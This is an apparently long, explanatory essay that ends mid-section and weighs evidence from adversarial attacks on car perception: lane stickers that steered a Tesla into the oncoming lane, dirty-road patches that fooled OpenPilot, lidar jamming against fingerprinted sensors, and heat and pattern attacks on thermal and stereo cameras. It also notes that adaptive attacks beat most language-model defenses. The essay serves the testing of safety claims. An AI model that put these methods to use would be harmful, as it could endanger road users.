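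| Success against 11 open-source detectors | For each detector, some pattern fools it in a digital test | Whether one pattern fools them all, or fools a camera in use |
| One public drive without a detection | The wrap may work on a real camera | Whether it usually does |
| Over 90% confidence for the unwrapped car | The camera was working | How often it misses ordinary cars |
| Detection with only the bodywork wrapped | A wrap on the bodywork alone is unreliable | How often it fails |
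| No trigger with the windows covered too | The full covering can work | Whether the pattern or the covered windows made the difference |

The last row needs the second kind of control, a Yaris with its body and windows covered in plain vinyl. *DarkCogswell* (2026), a blog post on hamradio.my, reports that Swearingen's clothing simulations used a similar control, a plain black garment, and that patterned garments evaded a camera-derived model in 148 of 240 trials (61.7%).

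A better test of the car would not be expensive. A team could make ten passes each with the car unwrapped, in plain vinyl, with only the bodywork patterned, and fully patterned. The team would mix the order, spread the 40 passes over several days on a closed lot, and have an outsider read the camera's log. If the fully patterned car escaped all ten times and the plain vinyl car never did, the results would indicate that the pattern works more than 74% of the time and plain vinyl less than 26%, so the difference would clearly be due to the pattern.

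Neither Carscoops article quotes a response from Flock to the demonstration. If the company says that its cameras detect the wrapped car, it should meet the same standard by showing at least 29 detections in a row, with the car's body and windows both covered and the camera on the settings customers use.

Swearingen is also partly a vendor, since he sells clothing. rawveg reports that his crowdfunding campaign, with a goal of $5,000, had raised $194,103 from 1,138 backers by September 4. The backers were paying for T-shirts, hoodies and neck gaiters, and a drive in a wrapped car is not evidence that a shirt hides its wearer. Fast Company adds that each garment in the limited edition gets its own pattern, so a successful test of one shirt would be weak evidence about the others unless someone tested a sample of them. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns offline so that camera operators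 can't train their software on them, which is sensible but makes independent testing harder.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) raised the general problem the day before the demonstration in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, which discusses adversarial clothing as a whole, not noRecognition. "Without serious testing, there is no reason to trust the technology," he wrote, and he worried that people would rely on it by mistake. Some testing exists, and Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* covers garments from five other makers. But Schneier pointed out that a new version of the recognition software could defeat clothing that had passed its tests. Someone wearing such a shirt to a protest would probably have no way of knowing that the cameras had been updated.

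## Test the claim that the driver will catch the error

Even an attack that works on nearly every pass does no harm if the driver corrects the car in time. Mobileye relied on this when it said its camera only supports a human driver, and so did Tesla after researchers used stickers to lead one of its cars into the oncoming lane. This answer makes the driver part of the defense, so you can test the driver like any other part. The defense works only if the driver is paying attention when the error begins and has enough time to act.

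### Keen Lab's stickers at a junction

The stickers were the work of Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent. The lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) identifies the target as a Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. Autopilot combines cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane.

The team had broken into the car's Autopilot computer and had full control of its software, so they could feed it their own images and read the results. Several of their findings therefore come from images that never passed through the camera.

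The team first tried to make a lane line disappear. Adding strong noise around the line in an image worked, but weaker noise had almost no effect. They then laid patches around a line on a real road, and the left line vanished from the car's display. The patches were so conspicuous that the team expected a driver to notice them. The team concluded that the lane recognition was robust and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

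Software that is good at completing damaged lines might also detect a line from a few marks, so the team tried the opposite attack. In an image, three tiny squares were enough to make the software detect a lane with high confidence. The team then put small stickers on the road in the middle of a junction. With Autosteer on, the car treated them as a continuation of the line on its right and followed them to the left. On the far side of the junction, it treated the left-hand line as its right-hand one and entered the oncoming lane.

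| Finding | Tested on | Must the attacker control the car's computer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with a gamepad | Real car | Yes | The team steered the car when parked, and at high speed with cruise control on |
| Wipers, altered image | Image fed into the computer | Yes | The software's rain score rose from 0.01 to 0.82, and the wipers started |
| Wipers, pattern on a screen | Real car | No | The wipers started |
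| Hidden lane line, altered image | Image fed into the computer | Yes | The line disappeared |
| Hidden lane line, patches | Real road | No | The left line disappeared from the display |
| False lane, three squares | Image fed into the computer | Yes | The software detected a lane |
| False lane, stickers at a junction | Real car | No | The car entered the oncoming lane |

The last row is a vehicle-level result on a product, but the team doesn't report the number of runs, the speed or the success rate. It also doesn't describe a control run without stickers, and a car might wander anyway when crossing a junction with no lane lines. News articles said there were three stickers on the road, but the team mentions only "some small stickers" there and gives the number three only for the squares in its image test.

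The gamepad result is a computer break-in and has nothing to do with what the camera sees. CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* conflated the remote steering with the wrong-lane result in its opening sentence, which attributed both to a firmware vulnerability.

### What Tesla answered, and what it had patched

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's reply to each finding. Tesla wrote that the stickers were "not a real-world concern given that a driver can easily override Autopilot" with the steering wheel or brakes and should be ready to do so at all times. It objected to the wiper finding on the grounds that drivers do not encounter a television directly in front of the windshield.

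Tesla said it had fixed the "primary vulnerability" behind the gamepad attack with security updates in 2017 and 2018, before the team reported the research. The team's appendix supports the claim about the 2018 update. Its break-in script worked on version 2018.6.1, and Tesla closed the hole in 2018.24, so the 2017 update can't have been enough to stop the script.

This patch concerned the break-in. The three replies contain no mention of a change to how the car detects lane markings. In its statement to CyberScoop, Tesla described the patch first and then included the stickers among "the rest of the findings", so a hurried reader could easily think Tesla had fixed the sticker problem too.

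Tesla did not dispute what the team had observed. KrASIA's *Tencent lab publishes findings on Tesla Autopilot flaws* reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called the research "solid work by Keen, as usual". According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla said the report did not qualify for a reward under its bug bounty program, but praised the time, effort and skill behind it. A company can praise research and still think the risk is small. Some outsiders agreed with Tesla. FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* cites experts who placed the trick outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles.

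Tencent's interests don't help much in judging the dispute. It owned Tesla shares, as Deng noted in the *South China Morning Post*, but it also wanted to build its own self-driving systems, as Schrader (2019) pointed out in *You Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground*.

Tesla says that a driver can override Autopilot and should be prepared to do so. Researchers can test the first claim, but the second is an instruction and isn't evidence of what drivers do.

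### How much time a driver needs

A driver prevents the harm only if they notice the error, decide what to do and act before the error becomes dangerous. Attack researchers often allow 2.5 seconds for this. Road designers in the United States use the same figure, a cautious one meant to cover most drivers, so many alert drivers are probably quicker.

At 20 meters per second (about 45 mph), a car travels 50 meters in the 2.5 seconds a driver may take to react. Braking hard, at 6 m/s², then takes another 33 meters. If stickers at a junction start to pull the car sideways 25 meters before it meets oncoming traffic, the driver has 1.25 seconds at 20 m/s, which is too little. At 10 m/s, the driver has 2.5 seconds, which may just be enough. Whether a driver could have caught the error in the Keen Lab test therefore depends partly on the car's speed, which was not reported.

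Other attacks leave the driver more time. A car that misreads McAfee's taped speed-limit sign and accelerates from 35 mph toward 85 takes more than seven seconds to get there, even at a brisk 3 m/s², and the driver can feel the acceleration.

A hidden stop sign is harder to catch because the only sign of the error is that the car doesn't brake. A car that normally stops for stop signs by itself would start braking gently (at 3.4 m/s²) from 30 mph about 26 meters before the line. A driver who waits until then to see whether it brakes, and needs one second to press the pedal, has 13 meters left, but even a hard stop takes 15 meters. To catch this error reliably, the driver has to brake before the car has visibly done anything wrong, and a driver who does that at every stop sign gets little help from the system.

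### A road patch that beats the reaction time

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020; presented at USENIX Security 2021) accounts for the driver by counting an attack as successful only if it pushes the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds.

The target was OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners can add to more than 80 car models by mounting a dashcam-like device. With full knowledge of the software, the researchers designed patches 5.4 meters wide and 24 to 36 meters long that resemble dirty road repairs. The dirt is gray and darker than the lane lines, and any lane line the patch covers appears on it unchanged.

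Fooling the system for one camera frame is harmless here because the car limits how fast the steering can turn. At 45 mph, one frame can shift the car by at most 0.3 millimeters. The patch has to fool the system frame after frame, and each small shift changes the camera's next view. The researchers therefore used a model of the car's motion to predict each new view while they optimized the patch's pattern.

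The tests covered 80 scenarios, made from 40 ten-second clips of recorded driving, each attacked once to the left and once to the right. Success meant a sideways shift of 0.735 meters on a highway or 0.285 meters on a local road. The faintest patches succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios, and the two more visible kinds succeeded in all of them. Successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average, in which time a car moving at 20 m/s travels 18 meters. At that speed, a driver who reacts 2.5 seconds after the drift starts does so 32 meters after the car has left its lane.

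A driver with both hands on the wheel may feel it turn and resist in less time than it takes to spot a hazard ahead, and the study didn't time anyone doing this. But even a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds is too late on average, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact reaction time.

The researchers' survey of 100 people also suggests that few drivers would see the patch coming and take over early. Even with the most visible patch, fewer than 25% said they would take over before the attack began to work. With the two fainter kinds, fewer than 15% said they would do so 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, about as many as for a clean repair. Manufacturers had given drivers no reason to be suspicious either. For the popular systems the researchers looked at, they had not listed dirty road patches among the conditions the systems could not handle.

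A car that leaves its lane may still avoid a crash. At 20 m/s, it passes the end of a 36-meter patch before the 2.5 seconds are over, and the system may then steer back by itself. To see whether the car would crash, Sato and colleagues ran OpenPilot in a driving simulator with a 70-meter patch. They started the car from 18 positions in each of two settings, and it hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run.

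They also installed OpenPilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove it at about 28 mph past cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten attack runs and in none of the ten control runs. Its other safety features barely helped:

- The lane departure warning stayed silent because it relied on the same misled lane detection.
- The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.
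- The automatic emergency brake never engaged. The researchers blame its cautious settings, though cardboard reflects radar poorly and the brake might have reacted to a real truck.

In these runs, the team fed the false lane positions directly into the software instead of putting a patch on the road, for safety reasons and because it had no private track. It tested printed patches only on a paper road at 1:12 scale, where a test with the real OpenPilot camera produced a steering command of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees the team had designed for. The Camry runs therefore show what happens after lane detection fails, but not that a printed patch makes it fail in a moving car.

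The study also does not show that the patch works on a Tesla or a Cadillac, as Sato and colleagues acknowledge. But its results help gauge the threat from the Keen Lab stickers. On roads that already had lane lines, a painted false line 12 meters long succeeded in only 2.5% of scenarios, compared with 66% for a dirty patch of that length. The Keen Lab stickers covered less than 5 meters, so they probably threaten mainly places without lines, such as junctions. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) nevertheless rates false lines as the more severe vulnerability, because anyone can put them down.

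### Whether drivers are watching

Ordinary crashes provide evidence about the other condition, attention. NHTSA investigated crashes of Teslas on Autopilot for more than two years and closed the case on April 25, 2024. Its report, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 reported crashes. The agency set aside 489, for reasons such as another driver being at fault or too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The agency counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a role.

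NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the length of time the hazard had been visible in the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could determine it.

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least 5 seconds to react, twice the 2.5 seconds that attack researchers allow. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with usable records of the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. The drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were engaged. Fortune (2022) reported that an earlier stage of the investigation had found that many drivers had their hands on the wheel and still did nothing.

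These figures show that drivers repeatedly fail to catch errors in normal use, even when the hazard is as obvious as a parked vehicle, and a few stickers on the road are harder to notice. The figures don't show how often drivers fail, because a crash file contains only the errors that nobody caught. It would look much the same if drivers corrected 999 errors out of every 1,000.

NHTSA's findings also raise doubts about the word "easily" in Tesla's reply. Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to steer by hand, and a firm enough correction switched Autosteer off but left the cruise control on. In 111 crashes, the car left the road after the driver had apparently switched Autosteer off this way by accident. Other makers' systems that the agency tested paused lane centering when the driver steered, then resumed it. A Tesla driver who corrected for a false lane could end up in a car that still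 held its speed but no longer steered itself.

A driver can also make a mistake by overriding the system. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the driver of a Model 3 that killed a woman in her Texas home had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

### The recall and its follow-up

In 2019, Tesla dismissed the stickers on the grounds that the driver is always ready. On December 12, 2023, it recalled all 2.03 million US cars with Autopilot. It acknowledged in its filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", and so might not keep the driver ready.

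The remedy was a software update with more effective driver warnings and changes to reduce confusion about which functions were on. By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had received it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure doesn't show whether drivers pay more attention.

On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened a follow-up inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Two weeks later, Fortune (2024) reported that investigators could find no difference between the attention warnings before and after the update. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

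It is unclear whether NHTSA had closed RQ24009, its follow-up to the recall, by December 2026. Anyone citing the recall as proof that Tesla has fixed the problem of driver attention should first check for a closing decision.

Tesla says that it tells customers to pay attention and that its software regularly reminds them to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*.

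Reminders and alerts help only if they come in time. Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, also needs a supervising driver, and NHTSA is investigating how it performs in poor visibility. E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* reports that the investigation covers more than 3 million cars and nine incidents, one of them fatal. NHTSA (2026) found that in some crashes the system did not detect that its view had deteriorated, or did not alert the driver early enough to react. A successful attack could leave the driver with even less warning. The software that detected a lane in three small squares did so with high confidence, so nothing prompted an alert.

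The crash evidence is still growing, but *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal records so heavily redacted that the public can learn little from them. This makes it hard to tell whether the drivers in these crashes had time to act.

### Measuring the driver

Attentive drivers do intervene, as the people at the wheel did in Nassi's and McAfee's tests of Teslas. But they knew something was about to happen, so their reactions are weak evidence of how a commuter would react after an hour on the highway. The size of Tesla's fleet is better evidence in the company's favor. With about two million cars in use, drivers must have corrected a great many Autopilot errors that never became crashes. NHTSA's analysis doesn't count those corrections.

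A company that relies on the driver to catch the error could test this directly by having ordinary owners drive with the system on for at least half an hour, on a closed track or in a simulator, and then introducing the error without warning. Each person could take part only once, because they would expect the error the second time. If 59 out of 59 drivers recovered in time, the company could be 95% confident that the true recovery rate was above 95% for that error at that speed.

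The result could then be used to estimate harm. Suppose an attack pushes a car out of its lane on half of all passes and drivers correct 95% of those errors in time. One pass in 40 would still end with an uncorrected error. If 1,000 affected cars used the road each day, there would be 25 uncorrected errors a day, compared with 500 if no driver intervened.

### Cars with nobody to override

Some cars no longer have a driver. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit into how Tesla had certified that the cars meet federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, won approval in July for paid rides in vehicles without human controls, according to a headline in Claims Journal's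 *Tesla Faces US Auto Safety Probe Over Risk of Suspension Failure* (2026).

Early complaints about driverless cars include errors that an attentive driver would probably correct. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition that cites three videos and alleges that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast past schools. NHTSA is also examining why Waymo's driverless cars kept passing stopped school buses after a recall meant to prevent it. Nobody has suggested that an attack was involved in either case.

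A passenger in a Cybercab can't grab the wheel when stickers cause the car to veer toward oncoming traffic. A remote operator would have to notice the error on a screen, and the video link's delay would add to the 2.5 seconds. Tesla's 2019 reply therefore doesn't apply to these vehicles, even if their cameras and software closely resemble those in the cars it sells to drivers.

At the time, the Keen Lab team argued instead that a car on ordinary roads should recognize the oncoming lane and ignore any marking that leads into it. Tesla could test whether a Cybercab does this by placing a few stickers at a closed junction, and include runs without them as a control.

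## Test the claim that a newer version or an extra sensor stops the attack

A company that doesn't count on the driver to correct the error usually points to its engineering. It may say that the researchers attacked an old version and that newer ones resist the attack, as Mobileye reportedly did, or that the car's other sensors would catch the error. Both claims are about the product, so anyone with access to it can check them.

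To check whether a newer version stops the attack, a tester first repeats the published attack on that version. If the attack fails, the tester tries an adaptive attack, meaning one redesigned by someone who knows the new defense. To check whether an extra sensor stops the attack, the tester misleads a single sensor to see whether the car still responds correctly using the others, then tries to mislead all of them at the same time.

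The failure of an old attack against an updated system is weak evidence alone that the update protects it, because attackers tailor an attack to its target, and almost any change to the target can make the attack fail. On one car that Wang's group tested, the same kind of sticker worked or failed depending on which research model the group had used to design it. Retraining a car's recognition model could likewise defeat a particular sticker without making the model any harder to fool with a new one.

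### Painted walls, and which Tesla

Before either test, the company has to name the version, as the response to a series of informal tests in March 2025 shows. Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, released a video in which a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot drove at about 40 mph through a foam wall with a picture of the road behind it. A second car, with lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), stopped in front of the wall. Viewers objected that Rober had used Autopilot instead of Full Self-Driving.

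Soon afterward, another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, put up a similar wall and drove two Teslas toward it with Full Self-Driving on. A Model Y with Hardware 3, Tesla's older computer and cameras, did not react, so the driver had to brake. A Cybertruck with Hardware 4 and a newer software release stopped by itself.

In that month's tests, a Hardware 3 Tesla drove into a painted wall and a Cybertruck stopped for one. The claim that "newer versions handle this" would have been fair for the Cybertruck but no help to the owner of a Hardware 3 car. The tests also don't show why the results differed, because the two vehicles had different computers, cameras, software and shapes. Testing one car before and after a software update would isolate the effect of the software.

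These tests were not controlled experiments. The walls differed, the runs were few, and the lidar in Rober's comparison car came from Luminar, which sells lidars. The failures still count, but the Cybertruck's success is weaker evidence because the test only repeated the old attack on a new version, and nobody had designed a wall to fool Hardware 4.

### How lidars defend themselves

Researchers have run both kinds of test on lidars, several of which have real defenses. A lidar fires a laser pulse and times the reflection. Light travels 30 centimeters in a billionth of a second, so a reflection that returns after 200 billionths of a second has traveled 60 meters, to an object 30 meters away and back. Many thousands of these measurements form a cloud of points, which recognition software searches for cars and people.

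An attacker can make a lidar measure false distances by firing a laser at it. In the older attacks, the attacker predicts when the lidar will fire and times each false pulse to match. The false points can form a car that isn't there. They can also replace the points on a real car with ones so close to the sensor that the lidar discards them, which hides the car.

Two features of newer lidars interfere with this attack. Randomized timing makes the moment of each pulse unpredictable, and if the attacker's guess is wrong by 10 billionths of a second, the false point lands 1.5 meters from where the attacker wanted it. With pulse fingerprinting, the lidar sends pulses in pairs, varies the gap between them, and accepts a reflection only if its gap matches. Manufacturers added both features to stop neighboring lidars from disturbing each other, not as security measures.

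### What the defenses stopped in 2024

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023; presented at NDSS 2024) examined nine lidars. Three were older models from 2016 and 2017. Of the six newer ones, five had randomized timing and one, the Hesai XT32, had pulse fingerprinting.

The defenses worked against the attacks that existed. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker could draw any chosen shape in the point cloud, but of the seven lidars on which the group measured this, it was possible only on the old VLP-16, the model used in nearly all earlier work. The older method of hiding objects failed on every newer sensor.

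The group then tried a jamming attack, which doesn't require predicting when the lidar fires. It floods the lidar with so many pulses that a false one drowns out nearly every true reflection. The table shows how many points the attack removed, out of those within the laser's reach. The last column gives the results of a driving simulation with Apollo, in which the attack began 20 meters from a stationary car.

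| Lidar | Defense | Older hiding attack | Points removed by jamming | Simulated collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | Works | 78% | 10 of 10 |
| VLP-32c | None | Works | 72% | 10 of 10 |
| Helios | Randomized timing | Fails | 25% (more in the central part of its view) | 10 of 10 |
| Horizon | Randomized timing | Fails | 80% | Not run |
| L515 | Randomized timing | Fails | 91% | Not run |
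| OS1-32 | Randomized timing | Fails | 28 points in total | Not run |
| XT32 | Fingerprints | Fails | 2% | 0 of 10 |

The Helios row shows that a lidar with randomized timing can be unsafe even if the older hiding attack fails against it. A manufacturer that repeated only that attack could have wrongly announced that its sensor was safe.

Jamming barely affected the OS1-32, but only because the sensor uses an unusual wavelength and the researchers had no suitable laser. The OS1-32 row is therefore not evidence for or against the sensor's randomized timing.

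With the XT32, the simulated car never hit anything in 70 attack runs, ten at each of seven starting distances, although the attack still hid the other car from Apollo's detector in up to 32% of model-level trials. A company using the XT32 could have cited these results in good faith as evidence that the sensor resisted the attack.

Fingerprints were much less effective against false objects and lowered the attack's success rate by only 3% on average. About 100 points of a false car still got through by chance, which was enough for most detectors to detect a car.

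The protection against false objects also depended on the recognition software that processed the sensor's data. Sato and colleagues calculated how far each of five randomized lidars would scatter the points of a false car, and fed the results to versions of one detector design trained on different data. Apollo's own version detected the false car in 10% of cases on average, compared with 88% when the timing was predictable. A version trained on the public nuScenes dataset detected it in 100% of cases, whether or not the timing was randomized. A customer's software can therefore undo the protection against false objects that a lidar maker promises.

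The researchers recommend as much randomness as possible, but not all of their figures support that. For a version trained on another public dataset, KITTI, the false car appeared in 2% of cases with the least scatter and in 60% with the most. They counted any detection that overlapped the intended spot, so widely scattered points may have produced some detections by accident.

### The redesigned attack of 2025

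A year later, much of the same team (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues) attacked fingerprinted lidars again in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They redesigned the jamming attack to concentrate on the moments when the lidar scans the object to be hidden. In a stationary indoor test, the original attack removed at most about 20% of the points from the XT32 or from a second fingerprinted lidar, the Hesai AT128, while the redesigned attack removed 96% and 100%. Outdoors, the redesigned attack hid a parked car 12 meters from the XT32 in 98% of frames over 15 seconds.

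The original attack, without the redesign, got past a third lidar with pulse fingerprinting, the Livox Mid-360. "Has pulse fingerprinting" is therefore too vague to count as a security claim.

The team also tested the attacks on a private road. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof past a pedestrian, who stood two meters beside the lane for safety, while the attack equipment aimed at the car from the roadside. The team did four runs at each of six speeds. With the Horizon, which has randomized timing, the original jamming attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time at 60 km/h until the car was 20 meters away, roughly the distance a car needs to brake from that speed. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 meters, so the attack caused the failures there.

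The result for the fingerprinted AT128 is much less clear. The table compares the attack's success rate at 60 km/h with how often the detector missed the pedestrian anyway.

| Distance to pedestrian | Missed without an attack | Attack "success" at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 50% | 72% |
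| 0–10 m | 68% | 27% |

The attack made a large difference beyond 30 meters but none between 20 and 30 meters, just before the car would have to brake. The authors attribute the drop to 50% at this closer range to their equipment sometimes failing to register the lidar's light, but their control row suggests that the attack had no effect there. The detector came from Apollo and may have been a poor match for this lidar. A better detector might have revealed a real effect at close range, or shown that the pedestrian became visible in time.

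The only crash in the study involved a VLP-32c, a 2017 lidar with neither randomized timing nor fingerprints. A small self-driving vehicle running Autoware at 5 km/h stopped seven meters short of an inflatable car in normal operation but hit it under attack. The authors think a crash at full speed is very likely feasible. That is a reasonable inference for older lidars, but nobody has yet shown an attack causing a crash in a vehicle with a fingerprinted one.

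The XT32's clean record lasted about a year, and its maker could no longer cite the simulation as evidence that fingerprints stop hiding attacks. Making the fingerprints more complex is difficult because eye-safety limits cap the laser's total power. If a lidar splits that power among *N* pulses for each measurement, its range falls to about 1/√*N* of its single-pulse range, so using four pulses would halve it.

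A company could instead claim that its car notices the jamming and slows down. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the false points as statistically indistinguishable from real ones, while Sato and colleagues think the random pattern should be easy to detect. Both can be right, because software may recognize that a whole region has turned into noise without being able to recover what was there. A tester could check the company's claim by jamming the lidar and timing how long the car takes to respond. The test would also have to specify the type of interference, because *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that electromagnetic signals can make a lidar malfunction too, and a defense based on laser pulses may do nothing about those.

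### When an extra sensor helps

Extra sensors are meant to force an attacker to fool several at once. A wall painted to look like a road can fool a camera, but a lidar measures a flat surface. If an attack fools the camera on 50% of passes and the lidar on 10%, and the two failures are independent, it fools both on only 5%.

Whether that 5% is the relevant number depends on what the car does when its sensors disagree. The table uses the same invented rates for a hiding attack and an appearing attack.

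| The car reacts to an object if | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor detects it | 5% | 55% |
| Both sensors detect it | 55% | 5% |

An extra sensor can therefore make one kind of attack harder and the other easier. Real systems combine sensors in more complicated ways, but a company that says "we also have radar" still needs to explain which reading the system uses when the sensors conflict. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, an attack that hides objects from a lidar leads to a collision provided that the lidar dominates the combined result.

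The assumption that two sensors fail independently can also be wrong. In *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues designed a single object, such as an oddly shaped traffic cone, that both sensors failed to detect. The attack relied on full knowledge of the software that combined the sensors' data. It succeeded in more than 90% of model-level tests, and in a simulator the car hit the object every time. The researchers also 3D-printed their objects and recorded them with a real camera and lidar, but they did not test the attack on a production car.

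The demonstration shows that using two sensors doesn't rule out an attack. It also supports part of the companies' argument, because the attacker had to build a solid object with a carefully calculated shape, which is much harder than putting tape on a sign.

Sato and colleagues go further and call sensor fusion, the combining of several sensors, far from sufficient as a defense, citing the low-speed crash as evidence. But the vehicle in that test detected obstacles with its lidar, so the crash shows little about a car that also checks its cameras and radar. Their argument about fitting several lidars is stronger. Overlapping lidars interfere with one another, so only one may cover each direction, and an attacker may need to fool only that one.

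### Stereo and thermal cameras

A second camera is a cheap extra sensor that, placed beside the first, makes it possible to measure distance. Software finds the same detail in both images and calculates its distance from how far it shifts between them. With a focal length of *f* pixels and cameras *B* meters apart, a shift of *d* pixels means a distance of *fB*/*d* meters.

Repeating patterns make this ambiguous because one stripe looks like the next. If *f* is 1,000 pixels and *B* is 0.3 meters, a car 20 meters ahead produces a shift of 15 pixels. If the car has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a shift of 20 pixels matches just as well, and the software may place the car at 15 meters. Both cameras see the same stripes, so the second can't correct the first.

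The University of Florida announced in September 2026 that a team led by Sara Rampazzi had found this weakness in several sensors, algorithms and AI models. When the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, a test vehicle's software judged part of it to be close enough to trigger braking, though it was actually farther away. Rampazzi said fences can cause the same error without an attacker. The announcement includes no error rates or product names.

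A repeated pattern does not always fool the depth software. *DepthVanish* (2025) tested a plain one on a small patch 7 meters away, and the software estimated the distance at 7.1 meters. The university says that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, so the result probably depends on the pattern and the software. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) instead covered whole objects with a calculated texture, which made them blend into the background in simulations and in recordings from real stereo cameras.

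Thermal cameras detect heat, so they help in darkness and fog. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial thermal cameras and found that an ordinary heat source, invisible to drivers, could hide pedestrians or create false ones. The problem arises in the camera's image processing, before any recognition software receives the picture. Some false pedestrians appeared minutes after the heat source was gone.

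In drives at 40 km/h, all three research detectors missed the pedestrian in every image from one camera, the FLIR Boson, and in 43% to 78% of images from another, the XK-C130. For at least the night tests, the researchers had adjusted the Boson to behave as it would in a scene with widely varying temperatures, so the 100% miss rate may not apply to every street.

The study also tested the extra-sensor claim directly, using two models that combine thermal and ordinary images. The researchers altered only the thermal images. One type of false pedestrian still fooled the first model in up to 98% of images and the second in up to 91%, although the ordinary images showed nobody there. The first model gives priority to thermal features, on the assumption that the ordinary camera can't see well. For that attack, adding the thermal camera created a weakness that the ordinary camera did not have.

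Adding the ordinary picture did help against another type of attack, which succeeded in at most 70% of images, compared with up to 94% for detectors that used thermal images alone. In the tests of models that combined both kinds of image, the false pedestrians were added digitally to recorded images.

The evidence on products is uneven, and a company is entitled to point that out.

| Attack | Part on sale that researchers tested | Complete car on sale? |
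|---|---|---|
| Lidar jamming | Lidars from several makers | No |
| Object that hides from camera and lidar | Real sensors recorded printed objects; the software was open-source | No |
| Patterns against stereo cameras | Several sensors, not named in the announcement | No; a university test vehicle |
| Heat against thermal cameras | Three thermal cameras, with research detectors | No |
| Painted wall | Tesla's cameras and software | Yes, but only informally |

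Several driverless-car companies, including Zoox and Nuro, have used thermal cameras, but Bhupathiraju and colleagues did not test any company's own recognition software. Sato's team could not buy the lidars that Waymo makes for its robotaxis. Those companies may have defenses that outsiders don't know about, and no outsider has shown whether such defenses work.

### The record of defenses under adaptive attack

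The lidar fingerprints followed a pattern familiar from image-recognition research. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them worked mainly by hiding the information that attackers use to decide which pixels to change, without making the model more robust. The researchers designed attacks that didn't need that information and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

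Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2020 with 13 newer defenses and got past all of them. Many of the defenses' designers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a specific defense. Designers want their defense to work and may stop looking once their first few ideas fail, so a company's internal test is more convincing if outsiders have also tried to break the defense. In 2025, researchers reported that adaptive attacks also defeated most of the language model defenses they tried.

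These results show that a defense's success against old attacks has been a poor guide to its success against new ones. They concern digital inputs, which an attacker can adjust precisely and try thousands of times, so they don't establish how likely a carmaker's fix is to fail.

Defenses can also fail because attackers get better equipment. Some software defenses for lidar assumed that attackers could not place enough false points to imitate a complete car. Imitating a car close ahead takes about 2,000 points, and attackers could once place only about 200. By 2024, Sato and colleagues could place more than 6,000 on the VLP-16 lidar.

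Academic defenses need the same scrutiny as commercial ones. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose three changes to thermal image processing, one of which cut the loss of detection accuracy from 50% to 4%. They report results only against the attacks they designed the changes to stop, so the evidence is at the same stage as the XT32's was in 2024.

### How much the attacker may know

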